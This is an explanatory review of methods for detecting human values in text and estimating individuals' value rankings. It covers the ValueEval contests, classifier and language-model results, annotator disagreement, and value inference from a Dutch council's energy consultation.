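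Annotators label the premise because the ethical reasoning takes place there, as Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues (2023) argue in *SemEval-2023 Task 4*. The conclusion alone would fit many values. For example, someone might argue for a better migration policy on the premise that it would keep the country safe, and that premise would belong under "security: societal".

One premise can also appeal to several values. Another argument in the dataset opposes torturing rapists because some of the accused are innocent, and it is labeled with both societal security and universalism: concern. A detector therefore has to classify each premise separately for every value on the list, and some premises appeal to none of them.

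### Why rare values score badly

*Precision* is the share of a detector's labels that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is low whenever precision or recall is low. Macro F1 averages the scores of all values, so a value that appears in one sentence out of 500 counts as much as the most common one. Micro F1 pools all the decisions before calculating a single score, so common values dominate it.

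A detector can look accurate and still do badly on a rare value. Suppose it finds 80 per cent of the sentences that appeal to a value and wrongly flags 1 per cent of those that don't. The table shows the results for 100,000 sentences at two frequencies, those of societal security and humility in the data for a 2024 contest.

| | Societal security | Humility |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences | 8.6% | 0.2% |
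| Sentences that appeal to the value | 8,600 | 200 |
| Sentences the detector finds | 6,880 | 160 |
| False alarms | 914 | 998 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

The detector has the same recall and false-alarm rate for both values, but about six out of seven of its humility labels are wrong. To score 0.84 on humility too, it would have to raise false alarms on only about 0.02 per cent of the sentences that don't express humility.

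Such a detector can still be useful if a person checks its work. Suppose 6 of the town's 3,000 comments come from residents who depend on electric medical equipment. The detector would find about five of them and wrongly flag about 30 others. Someone could read all 35 in a few minutes and discard the wrong ones. But if no one checks the labels before they are counted, the council will think the concern is about six times as common as it is.

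### Four ways to detect values

The oldest method is to count words. A researcher lists words associated with each value and calculates what share of a text they make up. If the list for self-direction contains "freedom" and "choose", a 20-word comment that uses each word once scores 0.10. It is easy to see where the score came from, but it can be misleading. "I decide what goes on my roof" scores zero because it contains neither word, while a complaint about parking in Freedom Street scores above zero because of the street's name.

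A *fine-tuned classifier* learns from examples that people have labelled. Developers start with a model such as BERT or its successor DeBERTa, which has already learned the patterns of language from a large amount of text. They add one output for each value, which gives the probability that a sentence expresses that value. Training raises the probabilities of the values that annotators chose and lowers the others. A sentence receives a label for each value whose probability reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a sentence that gets 0.35 for humility does not receive that label. These classifiers can learn to recognise values that a text implies without naming, but they need thousands of labelled examples and can detect only the values labelled in them.

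Prompting a large language model requires no labelled examples. The developer gives the model a list of values with definitions and asks which ones a text appeals to, so a council can easily use its own context-specific list, for which nobody has published training data. But the results can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tried four styles of prompt on four small models. The macro F1 of one model, Ministral 8B, ranged from 0.087 to 0.177 depending on the prompt. Defining each value in one line worked best for three of the four models, so it makes sense for a council to try such definitions before anything more elaborate.

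In the fourth method, one language model detects values and another reviews the result. In *Value Lens*, De la Cruz Fernández, Karanik and Ossowski (2025) first had a model write a description of each value from two articles on Schwartz's theory. Experts corrected the descriptions and added examples. A second model used them to label texts, and a third judged how strongly each text promoted or opposed the values found. The scale runs from strong support to strong resistance, with another category for texts that acknowledge a value but change its meaning. The third model also had to justify its judgement with evidence from the text.

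The justifications could help a council officer understand why a comment received a label. But the paper gives no results for the detector without the reviewer, so readers can't tell whether the reviewer improves the labels. It also doesn't compare the strength ratings with human judgements.

### Two contests

In 2022, Kiesel and co-authors published the first dataset in this series, Webis-ArgValues-22, along with their taxonomy of values. It had 5,270 arguments, 95 per cent of them from the United States. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues enlarged it for a public contest, ValueEval 2023. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes a second contest, held in 2024 with entirely different texts.

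| | ValueEval 2023 | ValueEval 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 9,324 arguments from six sources | 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos in nine languages |
| Labels | 54 values, grouped into 20 categories | 19 values, each attained or constrained |
| Annotators | Three crowd workers for each argument | More than 70 value scholars |
| Teams | 39 | 9 |
| Best macro F1 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
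| BERT baseline | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Simplest baseline | 0.26 (every value for every argument) | 0.06 (random labels) |

The 2023 winner averaged the predictions of 12 fine-tuned models. Its scores differed widely between values. The best system for "universalism: nature" scored 0.87, but no system scored above 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, face or humility. Oddly, for "universalism: objectivity", the category that Kiesel and co-authors had added to Schwartz's 19, labelling every argument with the value worked considerably better than the BERT baseline and many teams' systems. Kiesel and colleagues suggest a link with Schwartz's reason for leaving out such a value, which was that seeking the truth correlates with values all round his circle.

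The contest's best systems also often disagreed. At least one of the top five found 74 per cent of the correct labels, but all five found the same label in only 44 per cent of cases. A council could use such disagreements to decide which comments a person should read.

ValueEval 2024 was harder than the 2023 edition, mainly because values were much rarer. In the main 2023 dataset, about 90 per cent of arguments had at least two value categories. In the 2024 data, about half the sentences had no value at all and only 6 per cent had more than one. The sentences also came from longer texts, but most teams' systems read each one without its context. A sentence such as "They have had enough" could appeal to almost any value, depending on the text around it.

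The 2024 winner classified each sentence in its original language, using the two preceding sentences as context. The best system that used only English translations scored 0.28. One team prompted GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, without training it on the task, and scored 0.25, hardly better than the BERT baseline overall. But GPT-4o scored 0.15 on humility, while the winning system scored zero. Only about 150 sentences in the whole dataset appeal to humility, so a classifier has few examples to learn from, whereas a prompted model can rely on the definition.

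The official 2023 scores are never lower than the average of the F1 scores for each value, and can be much higher, because the organisers averaged precision and recall over all values before combining them. For example, if one value has precision 0.9 and recall 0.1, and another has the reverse, each has an F1 score of 0.18, but the organisers' formula gives 0.50. The 2024 winner's 19 published scores average 0.36, but its official score is 0.39, probably for the same reason.

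### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most careful recent comparisons use English translations of the 2024 data. In January 2026, Yeste and Rosso compared only models that run on one consumer graphics card. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* (2026), which they published in May, included much larger language models. Both studies average the F1 scores of the 19 values.

| System | Study | Macro F1 |
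|---|---|---|
| Three fine-tuned DeBERTa classifiers combined | Yeste and Rosso, January | 0.332 |
| One DeBERTa classifier with an adjusted threshold | January | 0.315 |
| One DeBERTa classifier with whole documents and value definitions | Yeste and Rosso, May | 0.314 |
| One DeBERTa classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | January | 0.282 |
| Two versions of Gemma 2 9B combined, one prompted and one fine-tuned | January | 0.277 |
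| Best prompted model with 12 to 123 billion parameters | May | 0.241 |
| Best single language model with 7 to 9 billion parameters | January | 0.238 |

Adjusting the classification threshold helped more than adding any feature. Humility, for example, is rare in the training data, so a classifier seldom gives it a probability above 0.5 and misses most cases. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.3 raised the score from 0.282 to 0.315 without retraining. Word lists added at most another 0.005, too little to distinguish from chance differences between training runs. They work best for values with a distinctive vocabulary, such as nature and tradition, which the classifier already detects well.

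Splitting the task between two models also failed to improve results. The first model decided whether a sentence appealed to any value, and the second identified the values only in sentences the first had accepted. The first model did reasonably well, with an F1 of about 0.73, but the second never saw the sentences it wrongly rejected. The two-stage system scored 0.302, compared with 0.316 for a single classifier with the same features.

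The May study tested whether detectors need more context. Providing the whole document helped the DeBERTa classifiers but generally not the prompted language models. Definitions and explanations of the values helped all of them. To find out why, Yeste and Rosso replaced the relevant explanations with random ones from the same collection. The classifier improved almost as much as it had with the relevant ones, apparently because it learned what the values meant from training with any of these texts. The prompted model improved only when the explanation fitted the sentence.

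Giving the classifier more information also caused new mistakes. In one article, a minister argued that a country needed immigration to sustain its living standards. With the whole article and two explanations of societal security, the classifier correctly changed its label for this argument from "benevolence: caring" to "security: societal". But it also wrongly added the new label to a sentence about following rules in the same article. Adding explanations changed the labels of some sentences. The labels became fully correct for 23 per cent of these sentences and stopped being correct for 20 per cent.

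The best classifier in May, which used documents and explanations, did no better than the January classifier, which read single sentences. Details of training and model choice may therefore matter as much as context. Neither study reported a score above the 2024 system's average of 0.36, although that system had the advantage of reading the original languages.

The two studies don't establish that small classifiers are better at this task than language models in general. The classifiers had about 45,000 labelled sentences to learn from, while the larger language models had none. All the language models tested also date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do. *EAVIT* (2025) concluded instead that language models identify values better than earlier methods, but it used them within a specially designed procedure, which may account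 for some of the difference.

Value Lens reports that it performs about as well as the leading systems from 2024, but the comparison is faulty. Its score of 0.328 is a micro F1 on the contest's validation data, while the scores it lists for most of its rivals are official macro F1 scores on the test data. Comparing its macro F1 of 0.301 with the winner's 0.36 is fairer, though the texts still differ. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues show that their system beat a fine-tuned BERT model, which scored 0.232, and this is a good result for a system without training examples. It found far more of the values than BERT did (recall 0.40 against 0.19), with slightly lower precision.

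These scores are too low for software to label individual residents' comments without a person checking the labels. If precision and recall were both 0.33, two out of three labels would be wrong, and the detector would miss two out of three appeals to a value. Many errors involve related values, such as societal security and following rules. Yeste and Rosso suggest treating confusion between neighbours on Schwartz's circle as less serious than confusion between distant values. This makes sense for a broad survey of a country's newspapers, but a council may have to choose between two neighbouring values.

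Differences in accuracy between values are a bigger problem for the town. The 2024 winner scored 0.63 on "universalism: nature", which covers landscape, and 0.27 on "self-direction: action", which covers control over one's home. A difference between the totals for these two labels could therefore reflect the detector's accuracy more than the residents' concerns. If the council knows the error rates for the comments it received, statistical methods can partly correct the totals, but they can't correct the label on any one comment.

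### When annotators disagree

Detecting values is hard partly because people disagree on the right labels too. The 2024 annotators were value scholars with special training, but their agreement averaged only 0.55 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on the same scale as kappa. It ranged from 0.37 for German to 0.70 for Greek. Each language team then discussed its disagreements and settled on one set of labels.

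Some disagreements between annotators are simple mistakes that discussion removes, but others arise because a text has more than one reasonable interpretation. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) discusses an argument that a multi-party system would bring new ideas to politics. Two annotators labelled it differently, though neither obviously misread it. One chose universalism, perhaps because more parties give more people a chance to take part. The other chose achievement and personal security, perhaps because new ideas help a government solve problems.

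Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) studied this on a larger scale in *Whose Values?*. In their study, 1,079 Americans each rated 30 social media posts for Schwartz's values. The full set contained 5,211 posts, with a median of six raters each. Agreement among raters was low. Everyone who rated a post saying that not all disabilities are visible agreed that it expressed concern for others and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Some read it as a reminder to be humble when judging strangers.

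Agreement between people and an unadapted language model was even lower. The researchers then fine-tuned a model and adapted it to each person using a few of that person's ratings. Its predictions correlated with a person's ratings 66 per cent more strongly than other people's ratings did, and 28 per cent more strongly than the consensus did. This is good evidence that much of the disagreement is consistent, because a model could not learn to predict people's careless mistakes. But the model predicts how someone reads a post, not what that person values.

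*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) seems to contradict this. On 4,503 posts, it found that language-model labels were closer to the annotators' consensus than individual annotators' labels were. Both findings can be true, because matching the average rating is easier than matching each person's rating. Suppose three people rate a post's humility at 0, 3 and 6. A model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but is 3 points away from two of the three people. Those two people are each 4.5 points from the average of the others' ratings, so the model scores better than they do even though both disagree with it.

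#### Predicting which arguments people will read differently

Homayounirad and colleagues tested two ways of finding arguments that people will interpret differently. They used eight common values and four annotators who had labelled many of the same arguments in the 2023 dataset. For each value, they counted an argument as subjective if at least one annotator disagreed with the others.

The first approach predicts each annotator's labels and looks for differences between the predictions. It scored between 0.25 and 0.36, worse than random guessing, which scored 0.51. One likely reason is that errors accumulate. If each prediction were right 80 per cent of the time and the errors were independent, all four would be right for 41 per cent of arguments. The second approach trains a model to predict disagreement directly, without predicting each annotator's labels. It scored between 0.65 and 0.80,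 and the best result came from a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

A council could use such a model to choose comments for a second reading, or a moderator could use it to decide when to ask a participant what she means. The model only flags possible disagreement and doesn't supply the different interpretations. There were also only four annotators, all with a Western background, so a more varied group might still disagree about arguments that these four read the same way.

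#### Majority labels or every reading

Most datasets keep one set of labels per text, often chosen by majority vote. A vote removes many careless errors and gives developers a single answer to train and test against. A council officer would also struggle to use six contradictory interpretations of every comment.

A majority vote can erase a value completely. Suppose three annotators read 100 comments. In 40 of them, exactly one annotator sees a wish for control over one's home, and in the other 60, none does. The majority label records that value in none of the 100 comments. Keeping every annotator's labels shows that 40 comments might express it and are worth rereading. If the same annotator saw it in all 40, the council should find out whether she misunderstood the definition or noticed something the others missed.

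On balance, it is better to keep every annotator's labels and calculate the majority from them when a single answer is needed. This takes little extra storage and lets others check whether a different rule would change the result. Publishing only the majority labels makes that check impossible. Neither method guarantees that the labels match what a resident meant, because three annotators can agree on the wrong interpretation. The resident is usually the best person to correct them.

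### New topics, languages and cultures

A detector that works on one kind of text often does worse on another. The 2023 contest tested this with arguments from two sources that the systems had not trained on. The winner's score fell from 0.56 on the main data to 0.40 on the Nahj al-Balagha, a collection of Islamic religious texts, and to 0.27 on New York Times articles about the pandemic. On the Times articles, the winner lost most of its lead over the BERT baseline, which scored 0.24, and another team scored highest, with 0.34. Only 80 arguments came from the newspaper, so small differences between systems mean little.

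The organisers of the 2024 contest also ran the 2023 winner on the new data without retraining it. It scored 0.20, below a BERT baseline trained on the new data, although in 2023 it had scored 0.14 higher than the BERT baseline. Kiesel and colleagues concluded that value detectors are not yet robust across genres.

Differences between languages are hard to interpret because each language had its own annotators and its own selection of texts. Annotators found values in 86 per cent of the Hebrew sentences but in only about 30 per cent of the French and English ones. Israeli newspapers and parties may appeal to values more often, or the Hebrew team may have applied the labels more generously. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to have several teams label the same texts.

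The arguments in the 2023 dataset came from several cultures, including India and China, but Homayounirad and colleagues report that all the annotators had a Western background. The labels on the Islamic texts therefore record how Westerners interpreted them in English translation. A detector could reproduce those labels perfectly and still be wrong about what the texts mean to Muslim readers. A cross-cultural test needs both texts from another culture and labels from people of that culture.

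A Dutch council would have an advantage because the 2024 dataset contains 10,982 Dutch sentences. However, journalists and politicians wrote them, and residents commenting on solar panels write differently. The safest course is to have people label a few hundred of the town's own comments, chosen at random, and test any detector on those before using it. That sample would contain too few examples of rare values to measure accuracy on them, so someone would have to search for more.

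### Values mentioned and values held

Even perfect labels would identify only the values a text mentions, which may not be the writer's own. For example, "The developer says the wind farm will mean cheap electricity, but I don't believe it" mentions low cost, although nothing in the sentence suggests that cost matters much to the writer. This is especially clear in news articles, where a journalist can quote a minister on security without expressing her own view.

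ValueEval 2024 dealt with part of this by having systems classify whether a text presents a value as *attained* or *constrained*. A sentence about a safer road shows security as attained, and one about a burglary shows it as constrained. This was fairly easy once the value in a sentence had been identified. The best systems scored 0.83, compared with 0.52 for random guesses.

But the distinction concerns what happens to the value, not the writer's attitude to it. "The turbines will spoil the view" presents landscape as constrained, whether the writer adds "and it breaks my heart" or "and I couldn't care less." Value Lens's scale from support to resistance comes closer to measuring attitude, if its ratings turn out to be reliable.

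People also choose arguments to suit their audience. A homeowner who worries about the price of her house may write about birds because she expects the council to care more about birds than about her finances. An annotator who labels her comment "universalism: nature" has read it correctly, but the label doesn't reflect her motive. Another resident might value safety above everything else but never mention it because nobody has proposed anything dangerous.

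Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier study in which van der Meer and co-authors (2023) used a value detector on 11.4 million Reddit comments to build value profiles of 19,000 users. Differences between profiles were associated with how much users disagreed, which suggests that the profiles contained some real information about the users. However, people also disagree about topics, and someone who mostly writes about hiking will mention nature often, whichever value matters most to her.

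Yeste and Rosso intend their detectors for research on large collections of text and advise against using them to profile individuals, moderate content automatically or make high-stakes decisions. Working with totals avoids attaching a doubtful label to a named person, but strategic arguments can still distort the results. If many residents mention birds because they think this will persuade the council, the total for nature will be too high, however many comments the council collects.

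In a consultation, the council can show residents the labels on their own comments and ask whether they fit, which a researcher studying old newspapers can't do. But even confirmed labels show only which values came up, not how the resident ranks them. Someone who mentions cost three times and landscape once may still prefer a higher bill to a spoiled view.

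## Estimating one person's value preferences

The council could find out how a resident ranks her values by asking her. Psychologists have designed questionnaires for this, some of which take only a few minutes. Alternatively, the council could work out her ranking from how she divided her points and what she wrote in the consultation.

### Asking with portraits

One of Schwartz's early questionnaires listed 56 values and asked people to rate each as a guiding principle in their lives. People with little schooling found this difficult, so he developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes other people and asks how much each is like the respondent. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), he recommended a short version for the European Social Survey.

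The survey used 21 portraits for its first 11 rounds. *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes* (Sommer, Dorer and colleagues, 2025) describes the 20 shorter ones that replaced them in the 2025–26 round. One of the portraits for self-direction is "It is important to this person to make their own decisions about their life." Respondents choose one of six answers, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The portraits don't name the values, so respondents don't have to work out what "self-direction" means.

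Respondents rate how much the portrait resembles them. Schwartz expected that if they were asked instead how much they resemble the portrait, they would think of all their own characteristics. They would fail to find most of these in a one-sentence portrait and might overlook that they shared its values.

People also use the answer scale differently. Some say that nearly every portrait is like them, while others rarely answer above the middle of the scale. Researchers therefore centre the scores by subtracting a person's average answer across all the portraits from her score for each value. In this invented example, the answers run from 1 to 6, and 6 means "very much like me".

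| | Self-direction | Average of all answers | Centred score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 5.0 | 5.2 | −0.2 |
| Neighbour | 4.0 | 3.0 | +1.0 |

The resident gave self-direction a higher score than her neighbour did, but she rated most other values even higher. The neighbour rated it well above his other values, so he is more likely to give something up for it. Schwartz argues that trade-offs between values guide what people do, and that researchers should therefore measure how important each value is relative to the others. GESIS, a German social science institute that documents the 21-portrait version, recommends centred scores for comparing people or groups, and the original scores for some statistical analyses that already correct for how people use the scale.

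Centring also removes some real differences. Someone who cares intensely about everything can end up with the same scores as someone who cares mildly about everything. This matters little for the energy plan, because the council has to choose between values.

A larger problem for an agent is that one person's scores are imprecise. In two studies, students filled in the portrait questionnaire twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany. Correlations between their first and second scores ranged from 0.62 for benevolence in Germany to 0.88 for security in Israel. When Israeli students filled in both the portrait questionnaire and the older one, correlations between the two questionnaires' scores for the same value ranged from 0.44 to 0.70. Errors of this size largely cancel out in a national average, but an agent advising one resident has only her answers. The new version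 can also produce scores for 19 narrower values, but each score except one depends on a single portrait.

### The complaint about context

Liscio and colleagues cite researchers who criticise value questionnaires as incomplete and insensitive to context. When a questionnaire describes a person who makes their own decisions, a resident who answers "very much like me" may be thinking of her career rather than her heating.

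Sommer and colleagues had a similar problem when they tested the new portraits in interviews with 21 people in Germany. Ukrainian refugees asked whether they should answer as the people they had been before the war or as they were now. One commented that traditions didn't matter at the moment because they were living in a foreign culture. The researchers added the word "now" to the instructions, which specifies the time respondents should think of but not the situation.

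Schwartz deliberately left out context. He describes a questionnaire by the political scientist Ronald Inglehart that asks people to choose among goals for their country and classes them as "materialist" or "postmaterialist". When later researchers replaced the goal "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. More people were classed as materialist with the jobs wording when unemployment was high, and with the prices wording when inflation was high.

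Answers to a question about energy bills would probably depend on the price of gas in the same way, which is a good reason for a council planning for the next 20 years to be cautious. But the council can't learn from general scores whether a resident would accept a higher bill to keep her view, so it also needs evidence from the decision itself.

### Why choices alone can't settle it

Choices in the consultation concern the energy plan, but people can make the same choice for very different reasons. In Schwartz's example, someone who names free speech as the most important goal for society may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears government control.

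Watching more choices sometimes helps. If a household with solar panels later has to choose between a cheap, dirty heater and an expensive, clean one, its choice should show whether saving money or cutting emissions matters more to it. This works only if the household chooses sensibly given what it wants.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows what happens without that assumption. It models a person as a *reward function*, which scores how much she wants each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

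Let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the reward for action *a* in situation *s*. Someone who perfectly maximises *R* behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −*R*:

argmax *R*(*s*, *a*) = argmin [−*R*(*s*, *a*)]

Suppose three energy tariffs would save a resident 100, 50 and 0 euros a year. She wants to save money and picks the first. Her neighbour wants to waste money but always mistakenly picks the tariff that wastes least, so he picks the first too. Because they would also act alike in every other situation, no amount of observation could show that they want opposite things.

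The same behaviour could also come from someone who wants nothing and acts only out of habit. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. If an agent has to act without knowing the reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one possible reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

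Preferring the simplest explanation gives us little reason to reject the idea that a man wants to waste money and consistently fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. This explanation is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so its program is hardly longer.

The habit explanation may be simpler than the true one, because a true account of a person would have to include her biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what she would pay for chocolate more than what she would pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support this claim with qualitative arguments rather than a proof, and their results assume a "reasonable" programming language.

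People often infer each other's values, and different observers often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions*. An agent can't learn them from observation alone, so its designers have to build them in.

A common model assumes that people usually choose what they prefer but sometimes make mistakes. The probability that a person chooses option *x* is proportional to exp(*βU*(*x*)), where *U*(*x*) is her overall score for the option and *β* measures how consistently she chooses the option she scores highest. If she scores a wind farm at 0.76 and rooftop panels at 0.54, and *β* is 10, she will choose the wind farm about 90 per cent of the time. The model works well when mistakes are occasional, but not when they are repeated. For example, a resident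 who never gets round to leaving an expensive tariff would appear to prefer paying more.

### From points to a ranking

In 2022, Siebert, Liscio and co-authors proposed five ways to estimate a person's ranking of values from a participatory value evaluation such as Súdwest-Fryslân's. Liscio and colleagues published an extended version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2025. They ranked only five of the 18 values annotators had found in residents' reasons, mostly because the others each appeared fewer than 250 times. The ranking for a resident who cared most about sharing benefits and burdens fairly, a value with 185 mentions, would therefore omit that value.

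Their starting point is a *value-option matrix*, a table that contains a 1 if a value is relevant to an option and a 0 if it isn't. Liscio and colleagues counted a value as relevant to an option if at least 20 reasons for that option, from all participants together, appealed to it. Everyone starts with the same matrix. Method C, for "choices", then adds up the points a person gave to the options for which each value is relevant:

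*U* = *VO* × *C*

*VO* is the matrix, *C* is the list of points, and *U* is the resulting list of scores. The table uses the paper's matrix and its example of a participant who divides her points 10, 20, 30, 20, 0 and 20.

| | 1. Municipality leads | 2. Inhabitants do it | 3. Market decides | 4. A few large sites | 5. Storage | 6. Major supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points** | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 20 | |
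| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

Landscape, for example, scores 10 + 20 + 20 + 0 + 20 = 70, because it is relevant to every option except the market. Cost-effectiveness scores highest, followed by cooperation, landscape, leadership and self-determination.

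The method is easy to follow but has serious weaknesses with this matrix. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to every option, so it gets all of every participant's points and ranks first or joint first. The first two options have a 1 for every value, so points given to them raise all five scores equally and don't help rank the values. On average, participants gave these two options more than half of their points.

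The matrix also gives common and rare reasons the same weight. Annotators found leadership 349 times in reasons for letting the municipality lead and self-determination 35 times, but both get a 1. If a resident supported that option for the sake of self-determination, her points would count equally towards leadership, because other residents supported it for that reason.

### Adding the reasons

The other four methods use what the person wrote. To extend the paper's example, suppose this participant gives only one reason. She supports letting the market decide because companies would take charge, and an annotator labels this reason with the value "leadership".

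Method M, for "motivations", ignores her points and counts how often she mentions each value. Leadership comes first with one mention, and the other four values tie at zero.

Method TB ("tie-breaker") starts from the ranking based on her points and uses her reasons only to separate tied values. Her points produced no ties, so her ranking stays the same. The method would help with a neighbour who gave all 100 points to "Inhabitants do it themselves", because every value would then score 100. If he mentioned only self-determination in his reasons, the method would rank it first and leave the other four tied.

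Method MC gives reasons priority over choices. She mentioned leadership for the market option, but her points ranked cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape above it. The method assumes that these three were not why she supported the market and sets their entries for that option to 0. Landscape already had a 0 there. Cost-effectiveness and cooperation each lose 30 points, which gives these scores:

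| | Method C | Method MC |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Cost-effectiveness and landscape now tie for first place, followed by leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Leadership is the only value she appealed to, but it moves up just one place, to third. It moves up only because cooperation loses points, as the method never adds points to the value a person mentions.

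Method MO handles reasons that conflict across options. Suppose she had instead justified "The municipality takes the lead" by leadership alone and "Inhabitants do it themselves" by self-determination alone. The shared matrix counts both values for both options, so one reason suggests that leadership matters more to her and the other suggests that self-determination does. Method MO counts each value only for the option where she mentioned it. With the same points as before, leadership falls from 60 to 40 and self-determination from 30 to 20, but the order of the five values stays the same.

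Liscio and colleagues also combined the methods, applying MO first, then MC, then TB, because this order gave better results than starting with MC. On average, the combined method reduced the number of 1s in a person's matrix from 21 to about 16. They warn that removing 1s could do harm if the matrix had few to begin with or if an agent repeated the process over several consultations.

### Comparing the rankings with human judgement

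To test the methods, Liscio and colleagues selected up to four pairs of values per participant on which the methods disagreed. Two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' points and reasons. For each pair, they judged which value mattered more to the participant, or said that the two were equal or that they couldn't tell. The evaluators did not see the methods' rankings.

The evaluators, who had the full text in front of them, made 1,047 judgements about how a participant ranked two values. They couldn't tell in 281 cases, which left 766 usable answers. Both evaluators had judged the same pair for the same person 269 times, and they agreed in 122 of those cases, or 45 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.247, not far above chance.

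On the 122 pairs where they agreed, the combined method matched them 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Most of this improvement seems to come from reading the reasons at all, since method M, which ignores the points, did almost as well as the combined method. Method MC also did well, while MO did slightly worse than choices alone.

The 2.64 figure probably overstates the improvement for values in general, because the test used only pairs on which the methods disagreed. The evaluators also judged each person from the same reasons that the methods used, which gave an advantage to methods that follow those reasons. Nobody asked the residents whether the rankings were right.

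The choice of method can considerably change the council's view of what its residents value. Averaged over all participants, leadership ranked first under method M, at the bottom together with self-determination under method C, and behind cost-effectiveness and landscape under the combined method. A council that looked only at how residents divided their points could easily conclude that they cared little about who took charge.

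### Whether reasons reveal values

Methods that estimate people's values from the reasons they give depend on Scheffler's view that people give weight to what they value when they deliberate. Liscio and colleagues infer that if a resident weighed her values when choosing, those values will appear in her explanation of the choice.

This goes further than Scheffler's view, which is about what people consider, not what they write down. A resident may have thought hard about cost but mentioned only leadership because cost seemed too obviously important to mention. Method MC would then wrongly treat cost as irrelevant to her choice.

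A deeper objection comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), which argues that moral judgements come mainly from intuition, not reasoning. If so, people may often make up their reasons after deciding. A resident who dislikes turbines on sight might sincerely explain that they waste public money. An estimate based on her explanation would be wrong about what moved her, and a longer comment might make that estimate more convincing without correcting it.

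Liscio and colleagues reply that they treat valuing as deliberation to support public participation and make it more legitimate, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. This is a reasonable aim for a consultation, since a council can answer an argument about wasted money but can do little about a dislike that nobody has mentioned. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues add that moral judgements often require complex reasoning when people's emotions conflict, as they may well do when residents have to choose between a low bill and a view they love.

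But the reply turns the estimate into a ranking of the values a resident is prepared to defend in public, which may not predict whether she will join a heating network next year. The reply also assumes that people's stated reasons can be trusted, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Writing is behaviour too, and someone who always argued for the opposite of what she wanted could write the same comments. The assumption is usually sensible, but we can't confirm it from the comments alone.

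### Asking the people whose answers conflict

If a resident's points and reasons suggest different rankings, the agent can ask her about it. The software may have misread her comment, or her choice may not fit the values she wrote about. The council can't question everyone, so Liscio and colleagues proposed starting with the people whose points and reasons conflict most.

They measure the conflict by the *Kemeny distance* between the ranking from method C and the ranking from method M:

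*d* = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |*x*(C)ⱼₖ − *x*(M)ⱼₖ|

For each ranking, *x*ⱼₖ is 1 if value *j* is above value *k*, −1 if it is below, and 0 if they tie. The sum counts every pair twice, so the formula halves it. A pair adds 2 to the distance if the rankings put its values in opposite orders, and 1 if the values tie in only one ranking. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

The invented participant who mentioned only leadership has a distance of 12. She gave three values more points than leadership, but her reasons rank leadership above all three, which adds 6. Her reasons also leave the four values other than leadership tied, although her points ranked them. Those four values form six pairs, which add another 6.

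Half of her distance therefore comes from what she didn't mention. If software found none of the five values in someone's comments, all ten pairs of values would tie. If that person's points produced no ties, the distance would be 10, even though nothing the person wrote contradicts those points. The average distance in the consultation was 8.0, so the procedure would contact this person before many people who had contradicted themselves.

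In each round, a language model labels the reasons nobody has checked yet, and the agent calculates each person's distance. The agent then asks the people with the largest distances whether the labels on their reasons are correct. The model learns from their corrections and labels the remaining reasons again in the next round.

Liscio and colleagues simulated this with the existing Súdwest-Fryslân data, using the annotators' labels in place of participants' answers. The model started with labels for 10 per cent of the available participants, and each round added 39 more. The researchers compared the procedure with picking people at random and with *uncertainty sampling*, which picks the comments whose predicted labels are least certain.

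With all three approaches, the model improved quickly and came close to its best performance after learning from about 30 per cent of the reasons. The new procedure was not clearly better than random selection at labelling comments or estimating rankings. Uncertainty sampling seemed slightly worse at estimating rankings early on, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion.

Liscio and colleagues suggest that correct labels matter most for estimating rankings, and that all three approaches were about equally good at providing correct labels. They also found that their procedure tended to select people who had written few reasons, as expected from the effect of ties. These people gave the model less text to learn from. A council could try counting only the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders, so that a lack of reasons would not be counted as a contradiction.

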